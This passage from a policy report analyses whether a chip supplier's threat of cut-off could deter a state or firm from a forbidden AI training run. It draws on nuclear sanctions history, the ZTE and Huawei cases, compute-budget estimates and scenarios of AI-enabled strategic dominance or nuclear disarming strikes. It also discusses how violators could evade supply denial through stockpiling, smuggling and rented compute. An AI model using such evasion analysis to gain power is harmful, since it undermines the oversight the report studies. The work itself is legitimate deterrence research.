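The nuclear record also shows how hard it is for a supplier to convince a target that complying will spare it the penalty. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller lists three conditions for deterrence: the threat must be credible, the penalty must outweigh the benefit of the weapon, and the target must believe that it can avoid the penalty by forgoing the weapon. Miller thinks the United States has repeatedly undermined that belief.

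Sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it dismantled its weapons programmes, and the United States then invaded it. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its government. In 2018 the Trump administration left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. A government that studies these cases may conclude that giving up a dangerous capability does not protect it.

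Rewards can fail because they are too easy to get. Andrew Coe argues in the discussion by Saunders and colleagues that American offers did not persuade France or Pakistan to give up their nuclear weapons programs, because both expected the benefits either way. A chip seller has to avoid the same mistake.

### ZTE and Huawei

The cut-off of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, was clearly a penalty for breaking rules. In March 2017 ZTE admitted shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion. The US Commerce Department also imposed a seven-year ban on buying American goods, but suspended it on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement. In April 2018 the department activated the ban because ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined employees involved in the scheme, when it had paid most of them their full bonuses.

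ZTE relied on American chips and software for its main products, and within a month of the ban it announced that it had stopped its major operations. In June it accepted a settlement that included a $1 billion penalty, another $400 million in escrow, a new board, and compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the ban in July, after about three months, but kept the option of imposing a new ten-year ban.

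The cut-off of ZTE, often cited to show the power of supply denial, forced the company to accept harsh terms, but the threat of it had not deterred the company. ZTE risked its existence over staff bonuses when the ban was already written and needed only a signature. No plausible gain could have justified this, so either its managers thought the chance of exposure was tiny or nobody compared the risk with the gain. The models in this report assume that a buyer weighs a threat as a single decision-maker would, which may not be true of a large organisation.

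Huawei's case is less clear. The United States accused the company of bank fraud and of violating sanctions on Iran, and in May 2019 put it on a list of firms that American suppliers may not serve without a licence. Washington also worried about Chinese equipment in telecoms networks, so the cut-off was partly a penalty and partly an attempt to hold a competitor back. It softened the restrictions at first with temporary licences. In 2020 it extended them to chips made abroad with American tools, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped producing for Huawei that September.

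According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, US export restrictions devastated Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, and forced it out of the market for several years. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, and its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. Yet Huawei did not seek terms like ZTE's. It used chips it had bought in advance, spent heavily on research and worked with Chinese suppliers. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and by 2024 its revenue had nearly recovered. Its Ascend chips are now among China's leading AI processors.

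With strong support from the Chinese state, Huawei needed about three years to replace part of what it had lost, whereas the follower in Gan's model overtakes a frozen leader in twelve months. A cut-off that fails to change a target's behaviour can therefore still slow it down for longer than a short contest lasts.

### Controls on advanced chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States stopped selling the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, and restricted the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the parts for building those machines. This was the broadest cut-off in the chip industry, and it was not a penalty for any particular violation. CSIS describes the controls as a response to years of grievances, including corporate espionage and the military use of commercial technology. But a Chinese company could not regain its supply by behaving well, because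 its license applications would still face a presumption of denial.

An earlier, narrower measure explains this choice. In 2015 the United States barred Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military research centres, but the centres bought them through shell companies, and one built new supercomputers with the banned chips. American officials concluded that they could not cut off the Chinese military without cutting off the whole country.

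The 2022 controls therefore provide little evidence about whether a threat would deter tampering, since they left buyers with nothing to protect by complying. They do show how a large state reacts to losing supply. CSIS reports that China had anticipated wider controls and was buying chipmaking equipment far faster than its factories needed it. But the machines need spare parts and regular visits from the supplier's engineers, and CSIS expected some factories to slow or halt production without them.

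The United States tightened the rules in 2023 and then began to relax them. In 2025 it blocked and later allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the rules. On 13 January 2026 it replaced the presumption of denial for the H200, a much stronger chip, with a review of each application. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports an estimate that China could buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year. The January change came a little over three years after the original ban, and Tang and Tran find no sign that China had changed its policies in return.

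The H200 licences are closer to supply denial than the ban was, because they come with conditions. Buyers may not resell the chips or let unauthorised users use them remotely, and buyers who break these rules could presumably lose later deliveries. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials could verify compliance inside China. They also report that Beijing limits its companies' purchases, sometimes by requiring them to buy domestic chips as well, and they expect the imports to serve as a "temporary bridge" while Chinese production grows.

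The buyer partly controls how much a cut-off would hurt. A government considering a breakout can first reduce its dependence on foreign chips, and it may do so for ordinary industrial reasons long before it decides to cheat. The threat of a cut-off would then be weaker. Monitoring can speed this up. Tang and Tran warn that strict conditions on chips may encourage buyers to rely on their own, and so "compress the period of interdependence" on which the seller's influence depends. Governed chips would carry stricter conditions than any chip on sale today.

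Rented chips are an exception. Chinese companies also use advanced chips through foreign cloud services, and a cloud provider can in principle revoke access at once, which takes away computing the violator is already using. For the same reason, a government planning a forbidden run would be unlikely to do it on rented machines.

### Firms, states and the prize

The cases suggest that a cut-off works best against a company that needs supplies for the next quarter. A state that sees its goal as a matter of security may absorb the loss, which may later ease.

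| Target | Was it a penalty for a violation? | Prize | Response | Length of cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, after 1974 | Yes, but devised afterwards | Security against China and Pakistan | Kept its weapons option and tested again in 1998 | Until 2008, with gaps |
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | Threatened for continuing a weapons programme | Security without American protection | Stopped | No lasting cut-off |
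| Pakistan, 1998 | Yes, announced in advance | Parity with India | Kept its weapons | About three years |
| ZTE, 2018 | Yes, announced in advance | Minor savings | Paid and replaced its board | Three months |
| Huawei, from 2019 | Partly | Market position | Built a domestic supply chain | Years, with no settlement like ZTE's |
| Chinese AI chip buyers, from 2022 | No | Not applicable | Built, hoarded, rented and smuggled | Over three years, then partly eased |

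Whether a target gave way depended more on how much it would still need from its supplier after getting what it wanted than on whether it was a firm or a state. South Korea and Taiwan both wanted the bomb for their security, and both gave way. South Korea would have needed American troops and markets with or without a bomb. India needed little from its suppliers and held out. Huawei, a company, also held out after losing most of its advanced chips, with a government willing to pay for a replacement.

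The supplier's other interests seem to have influenced the easing of penalties more than the violation did. Washington waived sanctions on Pakistan because of the war in Afghanistan and restored nuclear trade with India to build a partnership. Neither state had to give up its nuclear weapons. A supplier can offer to resume sales in exchange for other things it wants, so it will keep finding reasons to do so. A state that had just made a breakthrough in AI would be a particularly valuable partner or a particularly dangerous enemy, so the pressure to restore its supply could be strong.

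### Bombs and models

A finished bomb still deters if suppliers cut off the state that built it. Immediately after its 1998 tests, Pakistan's weapons protected it just as well with sanctions as without them. An AI model needs chips to run, so a cut-off could reduce the value of an AI advantage as well as punish the state that gained it. Supply denial may therefore be more effective against AI than the nuclear cases suggest. Huawei is a better comparison in this respect because losing chips damaged the products it was trying to sell.

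The violator would, however, keep the chips it already had, which last for years. This kind of shortage can take effect very slowly. The Tarapur station lost its original supplier, its spare parts and then its second supplier, and was still generating electricity decades later.

The nuclear cases could also overstate how well the threat of a cut-off deters, because none of these states expected to win outright. A bomb protected India from its neighbours but did not let it force anyone to sell it uranium, and it waited 34 years for the suppliers to relent. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to wait. In the nuclear cases, the potential gains were moderate and the states still depended on their suppliers. Under those conditions, the model of one forbidden run also predicts that supply denial will work fairly well.

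Nuclear programmes also take years, which gave the United States time to discover the work in South Korea and Taiwan, threaten both governments and negotiate before either had a weapon. A training run takes weeks or months. If inspectors find it only after it has ended, the seller will be devising a penalty for something that has already happened, as Washington was after India's 1974 nuclear test.

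## What a violator still needs after the training run

The main reply to the case against supply denial is that a violator would still need chips after its forbidden training run. To gain power from the model, it would have to run many copies, because one copy can do only one job at a time. It would have to train better models, because rivals will catch up with a model that never improves. It would also have to do more research, because nobody yet knows how to build those better models.

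Rivals tend to catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI computing, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. For cyberattack skills, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a gap of six to seven months. But these gaps probably understate how long a secret model would stay ahead, because rivals learn from models they can use, and they couldn't use a secret one. For example, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models.

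Companies that already have leading models keep spending heavily on chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's success depends on access to computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its share sale, puts its commitments at about $800 billion and expects it to need more. On this reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. These commitments show what a well-informed company thinks it needs to stay ahead. A government seeking a decisive lead might need less, since it would have no paying customers to serve.

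### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27 per cent went on serving paying customers, and up to 7 per cent on free access. The outlet estimates that at least 66 per cent went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, compared with about 52 per cent a year earlier.

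The figures for other periods are rougher. Epoch AI relies on press reports for Anthropic's spending in 2025 and OpenAI's in 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and users, but elsewhere Epoch AI assumes that users took about 40 per cent while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model.

| Developer and period | Running models for users | Research and training |
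|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion (26%) | About $5 billion (74%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion (40%) | $4.1 billion (60%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to $3.0 billion (34%) | At least $5.9 billion (66%) |

The final training run, which produces the released model, takes only a small part of a company's research budget. Denain and Wu estimate its share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final run's share of computation is larger than its share of spending.

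This supports the reply. If a violator followed OpenAI's pattern, developing its next model would cost about ten times as much as the final run. A violator that could copy others' methods would need fewer experiments. That may explain the final run's higher share at MiniMax, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell. The final run can also shrink while research grows. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, in years when OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

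The same accounts show that a developer cut off from new chips could move the ones it has from serving customers to research. Anthropic describes its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could make this switch. If OpenAI had done so in 2025, it would have doubled its research compute without buying a chip. A government whose chips mostly serve its own companies and citizens could do the same, though this would somewhat harm its economy.

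### Computing power per task

A model that gives one short reply uses little computing power. Reasoning models use more because they write long intermediate work before answering. Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use still more because they repeatedly process a growing record of what they have done. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, notes that long agent sessions strain memory and the links between chips as well as raw computing power.

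There are few public figures on how much computing power each task takes, but total use is rising fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently doubled about every month. That pace would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year, so it can't last long. Epoch AI also finds that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

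Individual tasks are getting cheaper. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware. Total use can still rise because people give agents longer tasks and more of them. A violator would probably do the same, so it could use almost any number of chips, but whether it would need more to win depends on how much it could do with those it already had.

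### Copies on a training cluster

An estimate of how many copies a violator could run on its training chips can start with a cluster equivalent to 300,000 Nvidia H100s, the size of the largest single site that Epoch AI listed for June 2025. At 30 per cent of peak speed, this cluster could carry out 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about nine weeks, as many as the largest training run Epoch AI lists, which was for xAI's Grok 4.

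The number of copies then follows from a few assumptions.

1. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Running a model uses only part of this, here 10 per cent, or 10¹⁴. Denain and Wu use ranges from 1 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that consists largely of running the model.
2. Writing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses. A model using 500 billion parameters at a time needs about 10¹² operations per token.
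3. Each chip therefore writes about 100 tokens a second, and the cluster writes 30 million.
4. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second without stopping, the cluster runs 600,000 copies.

The calculation also assumes that the model and each copy's working record fit in the chips' memory, that links between chips don't slow the work, and that the cluster does nothing else. It ignores the compute needed for reading. The next table changes one assumption at a time and then combines the changes.

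| Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|
| As above | 600,000 |
| Half of the capacity goes on reading | 300,000 |
| The model uses five times as many parameters | 120,000 |
| Chips run at 1 per cent of peak speed | 60,000 |
| All three changes | 6,000 |

Even the lowest figure, 6,000 copies, is a large workforce because copies work around the clock. Together they would work as many hours as about 25,000 people on a 40-hour week, though an hour of a copy's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. Under the first set of assumptions, an agent that wrote continuously for eight hours would use about four chip-hours, which would cost $6 to $12 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

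A violator with a cluster this large would probably have enough copies of its AI, but it would be more likely to run short of chips for experiments and training. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, a leading company uses only 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to run AI researchers and about 35 per cent for their experiments. In the example, 5 per cent of the cluster would run 30,000 researchers, who would share 105,000 chips for experiments, or 3.5 each.

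Training successors would be harder still. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times as large would occupy the whole cluster for nearly 11 months, and one 25 times as large for about four and a half years, even if no chip failed. A violator could train a second model of the same size soon after the first, but would fall behind rivals who kept scaling up.

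### Copied weights and cheaper models

A violator could also run its model on chips elsewhere, because the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are easy to copy. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies and smaller firms, and a violator could try to rent some of it through intermediaries. It could also smuggle chips. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in that period, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

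Better software reduces the number of chips a violator needs. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of the drop comes from newer chips and lower profit margins, which would not help a buyer who had been cut off. But if software alone brought a ninefold gain in a year, a cluster that lost 9 per cent of its chips over that year could still end it doing about eight times as much of the same work.

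Rivals would make similar gains in software, so better software alone would not restore the violator's position relative to them. This matters only if the violator's advantage depends on having more computing power than others. If the forbidden model instead finds a way to disable rivals' defences that a fixed number of copies can carry out, the violator needs only enough computing power to run those copies, and more efficient software reduces that amount each year. A cut-off would then have much less effect, because rivals' extra chips would help only if they could also fix their defences in time.

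### How fast a cut-off bites

The violator's fleet shrinks as chips fail, and rivals' fleets keep growing. If a fraction f of its chips fails each year and rivals' computing power grows by a factor G, a violator that was level with its rivals when the seller cut it off has

((1−f)/G)^t

of their computing power after t years. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable value of G for the world as a whole.

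Leading developers have grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compute spending grew fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The following results assume a failure rate of 9 per cent a year.

| Time since the cut-off | G = 2.5 | G = 4 |
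|---|---|---|
| One month | 92% | 88% |
| Six months | 60% | 48% |
| One year | 36% | 23% |
| Two years | 13% | 5% |
| Three years | 5% | 1% |

The failure rate makes little difference. With G = 2.5, the share after one year is 40 per cent if no chips fail and 32 per cent if a fifth do. Nearly all of the relative decline comes from rivals' growth, and after two years the violator would still have 83 per cent of its original chips. Refusing spare parts and servicing as well as new chips would therefore add little to the penalty.

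Chip failures still matter to a violator that needs its whole cluster for one job. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large research system with Nvidia A40, A100 and H100 chips. It projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more chips than the work requires, to cover failures. Rivals also need spares, but unlike the violator, they can still buy them.

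The violator may fall behind faster in running AI agents than the table suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If the whole difference came from newer chips, a violator cut off from them would have only 20 per cent of its rivals' capacity to run agents after a year, instead of 36. To the extent that the difference came from software, the violator could make similar gains on its old chips.

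The amount of computing power the violator starts with also matters. A violator with 300,000 H100-equivalents would have had 17 per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and about 2 per cent of the world's. After a year of cut-off at G = 2.5, it would have only 6 per cent of OpenAI's. Its rivals could also move chips from ordinary business to the contest, and they have far more to move. Starting at parity is a realistic assumption only for a very large state or a leading company.

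### Stockpiles and domestic factories

A buyer planning a breakout can prepare for a cut-off by stockpiling chips. At G = 2.5, a reserve as large as its working fleet would give it about eight extra months before its computing power fell to any given share of its rivals'. At G = 4, it would gain between five and six months. A stockpile helps a great deal in a short contest but much less in a long one. It is also expensive, because the buyer pays for chips that sit idle while newer ones overtake them. The buyer could avoid leaving chips idle by putting them to ordinary use and switching them to the contest later.

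Stockpiled components can be more useful than stockpiled chips if the buyer has factories that can use them. Huawei reportedly stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on. Such a stockpile lets a company keep assembling processors after foreign suppliers stop selling it memory, the part it finds hardest to replace.

Domestic production slows the decline in a buyer's relative computing power but probably can't stop it. Suppose a buyer has a million chips at parity and its factories add 300,000 comparable ones a year. After one year it has 48 per cent of its rivals' computing power, compared with 36 per cent without the factories. After two years it has 22 per cent, compared with 13. To stay level, it would need to add 1.59 million chips in the first year. Tang and Tran report an estimate that puts China's 2026 output at fewer than half a million chips comparable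 to the H200. That output would matter more to a buyer with a smaller fleet, but that buyer would also be further from parity.

### Research without more chips

A violator short of chips might make up for it with better software. If its new model could do the work of AI researchers, the violator could use it to look for ways to train and run models with less computing power. Each success would let the violator run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Economists disagree about whether this process could keep accelerating without new hardware. If it could, a cut-off would lose most of its effect.

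Much of the dispute is about whether thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, while if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers there are.

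The two models give opposite answers on whether researchers can substitute for computing power. The first counts research computing power in raw operations and finds an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, because companies shifted their spending towards computing as it became cheaper relative to wages. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run. Its estimate is −0.10, because companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as their price rose faster than wages. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

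A violator's position depends heavily on how easily researchers can substitute for compute. Suppose that a year after a cut-off it has 36 per cent of its rivals' research compute but ten times as many researchers, nearly all of them copies of its model. If both inputs carry equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, its research effort is almost four times its rivals'. If the elasticity is 0.5, its effort is 70 per cent of theirs, and adding more copies could not raise it above 73 per cent.

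Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, and they assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption weakens the second model most, because it holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run. Whitfill and Wu are unsure which model is right.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. In the model, AI improves by learning to do more of the tasks in AI research and by doing them with less computing power, and both have to happen fast enough for progress to accelerate. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it still can't do hold back the rest of the research, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more of them.

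Tadepalli estimates the returns to research effort for new tasks and for efficiency. A return above 1 means that each doubling of effort more than doubles the result. The central estimate is 3.45 for new tasks (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of the simulations. It accelerates in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

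An acceleration can also be too slow to help a violator. In Tadepalli's model, the weaker of the two returns determines long-run growth. With a return of 1.07, each doubling of all the research done so far would raise the rate of progress by only about 5 per cent, whereas a return of 2.52 would nearly triple the rate. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, which a violator cut off from supply would be short of. The 49 per cent is therefore probably too high for such a violator, even though Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed.

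Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for progress to sustain itself. They measure AI capability on an index kept by Epoch AI and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. The effect has been growing recently, so they think progress could still accelerate in the near future. They also describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part limits further gains. For example, a program that already runs at half its maximum speed can only double in speed.

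A short burst of progress could be enough for some violators. But a violator that wanted to stay ahead for years without new chips would need progress that sustained itself, and on present evidence the odds of that are no better than even.

### Weeks, a year or several years

How much a cut-off helps therefore depends on how long the violator needs to make its lead secure. In the model of one forbidden run, that time affects both p, the chance that the bid succeeds, and λ, the share of the penalty a winner still feels.

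Suppose a buyer level with its rivals has a 40 per cent chance of success, p, with full supply, and the seller cuts it off as soon as the training run ends. Suppose also that p falls in proportion to the buyer's computing power relative to its rivals halfway through the contest. This rule is crude, but it shows the direction and rough size of the change.

λ is calculated here on the assumption that victory ends the penalty completely. A winner still goes without new chips until then, and with a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the first t years make up 1 − 0.9^t of a permanent loss. The table uses G = 2.5, f = 9 per cent and, as before, K = 0.3 and certain detection. Its last column shows the chance of success above which a buyer violates when winning is worth twice as much as complying (W = 2).

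| Time needed to secure the lead | Compute relative to rivals at the end | Chance of success | λ | Buyer violates above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 84% | 37% | 0.02 | 23% |
| One year | 36% | 24% | 0.10 | 24% |
| Three years | 5% | 9% | 0.27 | 25% |

The threat of a chip cutoff does not deter a two-month bid but easily deters a three-year one. A one-year bid is close to break-even, and with rivals growing fourfold a year, its chance of success would drop to 19 per cent, so the buyer would comply. Almost all of the deterrent effect comes from the lower chance of success, p. Even after three years without new chips, λ moves the threshold by only about two percentage points.

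A higher λ would matter mainly in the one-year case. If the winner still needed foreign chips and the seller still refused to supply them, λ would be 1 and the threshold would be 30 per cent, which would clearly deter a buyer with a 24 per cent chance of winning. The two-month buyer would still violate. If the prize were ten times the value of complying, the threshold would be about 3 per cent, and all three buyers would violate.

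The rule linking p to computing power could be wrong in either direction. If the violator needs only a fixed amount of work from its model, its chance of success would fall much less than the rule predicts, and a long bid could remain attractive. If it has to train a better model before its rivals do, its chance would probably fall faster, because the largest runs need the most chips.

In a two-month bid, the seller's refusal to supply more chips would lower the violator's chance of success by only about three percentage points, unless the licences on the chips it already has expire.

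## Whether one training run could settle the contest, and who believes it

A two-month bid makes sense only to leaders who think a single training run could settle the contest in about that time. A chip seller has reason to care whether buyers believe this and whether it is true, since evidence might change their minds.

### How a small lead could grow

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which design the next generation of AI without human help. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, it would fit a decade of progress into a year. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the first developer to start might keep its lead for years, or indefinitely.

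A speed-up of this kind makes a small lead matter more, even if the follower later gets the same speed-up. Suppose the leader automates its research seven months before its nearest rival. In those seven months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at the old pace, so the rival faces technology that is almost six years ahead. If automation only doubled the pace, the same lead would amount to 14 months of progress.

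MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the argument to technology in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people, total research effort will therefore grow much faster. They expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with slower gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Most weapons need physical tests, so they probably belong with the slower fields, though cyberattacks are an exception.

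A state must then turn its technological lead into power over rivals, and *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of such power. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and could then do as it liked with those rivals. Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect economic power to depend on how many chips a country has to run its AI. A chip cut-off would therefore hurt a violator seeking economic dominance much more than one planning a cyberattack.

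### Whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal

A state with nuclear weapons deters attack because enough of them would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker. A rival that kept this second-strike capability could still stop the winner of an AI race from getting some of what it wanted.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could remove this protection by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to stop the victim from launching while the attack was on its way, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, hit all its silos, intercept whatever survived, and be willing to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has prevented this so far. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, a country cannot afford to defend itself against a large arsenal. If AI cut the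 price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the country could afford that defense.

The evidence for such a price cut comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales took 21 to 22 per cent. AI might do most of this work. But even if all of it became free, the remaining 31 to 51 per cent would limit the fall in total costs to a factor of two or three. For a tenfold drop, production costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives one reason to think this possible. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, because its makers spread design and testing costs over few units. It is less clear that fuel, metal and assembly would get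 cheaper in the same way.

For a chip seller, the time needed to prepare a disarming strike matters more than the price. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that this would take a state two to five years after it gained a sufficient AI lead. The plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in space. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If each shot is independent, stopping one warhead with 99 per cent confidence takes six interceptors, so all 44 would cover about seven warheads.

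A chip cut-off has time to work against a bid this slow. The buyer in the earlier calculation had a 40 per cent chance of success with full supply, and this chance fell with its share of computing power. If the seller cut off its chips at the end of the training run, its chance would drop to 15 per cent in a two-year bid and 3 per cent in a five-year bid. At W = 2 the buyer would need a chance of about 25 per cent to go ahead, so it would comply in both cases. At W = 10 it would still attempt the two-year bid, but would only break even on the five-year bid.

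### Why surviving weapons limit the prize

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, doubt that AI will make any state confident enough to attempt a disarming strike. The attacker has to find every weapon at the same moment. States hide mobile launchers in tunnels and under nets and bridges. Submarines are quiet, and seawater blocks almost all radar. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of tracking each of ten submarines would have only a 60 per cent chance of tracking them all.

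The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, and the victim can cheaply add to the attacker's doubts by using decoy vehicles or playing submarine recordings underwater. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a president would hesitate to stake the country on an AI system's assessment that it had found every target.

They take fast AI progress seriously, however. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. Rivals could easily see new networks of sensors and interceptors, and would have time to respond. But a government might also use AI to search the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects and find launchers that its analysts had missed, and its rivals might not notice. This is probably the most plausible way for a single training run to threaten a nuclear arsenal within months, and a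 chip cut-off would do little to stop it because it needs little new hardware.

Governments have held large military leads before without fully using them. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. According to Pimpale's longer essay, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and a secret government study in 1983 indicated that, under generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Winter-Levy adds that technological superiority did not bring the United States political victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan. These cases suggest that leaders want near certainty before a disarming strike, though a government that feared for its survival might accept worse odds.

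Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if nuclear deterrence holds, the winner of an AI race will not rule the world. It could still win wars in places its rivals would not risk a nuclear exchange to defend. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. States that feared for their arsenals could also protect them with "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone regularly stops them. Such systems would make an accidental launch more likely.

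Whether nuclear deterrence holds also affects λ, the share of the cut-off that still affects a winner. Of the main supplier countries, only the United States has nuclear weapons. A winner with subnuclear dominance could threaten the others, which could keep refusing to sell only if a nuclear-armed ally would risk war for them. But the winner could not safely force the United States to sell, and seizing one factory would not give it the whole supply chain. λ would therefore probably be well above zero. With a strategic monopoly, it would be close to zero because nobody could refuse to sell.

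A state might also overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent without destroying its weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, lists "escalation management" alongside first strikes and missile defences. In this approach, the stronger state would take what it wanted in steps too small to justify a nuclear response. This would be slow, and it would work best for gains at the edges of the rival's interests.

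### Followers, thieves and slow institutions

Even without nuclear weapons, a lead has to last long enough to be useful. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, not on who first crosses a single threshold. If the United States built a superintelligence a week before China, it would not automatically become supreme. A rival that always stayed close behind would probably keep its independence.

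A follower can close the gap by copying methods or stealing the model's weights, possibly even late in the process. Delaney notes that stolen weights would help China less than one might expect, because it has fewer chips to run them on. But if a rival stole the model of a violator that had been cut off from chips, the rival could run more copies of it than the violator could, so theft and the cutoff would reinforce each other.

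In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The improvement in military capability must be extremely rapid or sudden, and it must undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. If the gains are gradual, other states can start their own projects and keep up. The paper compares gradual gains to the Industrial Revolution, when new technology spread slowly through several economies.

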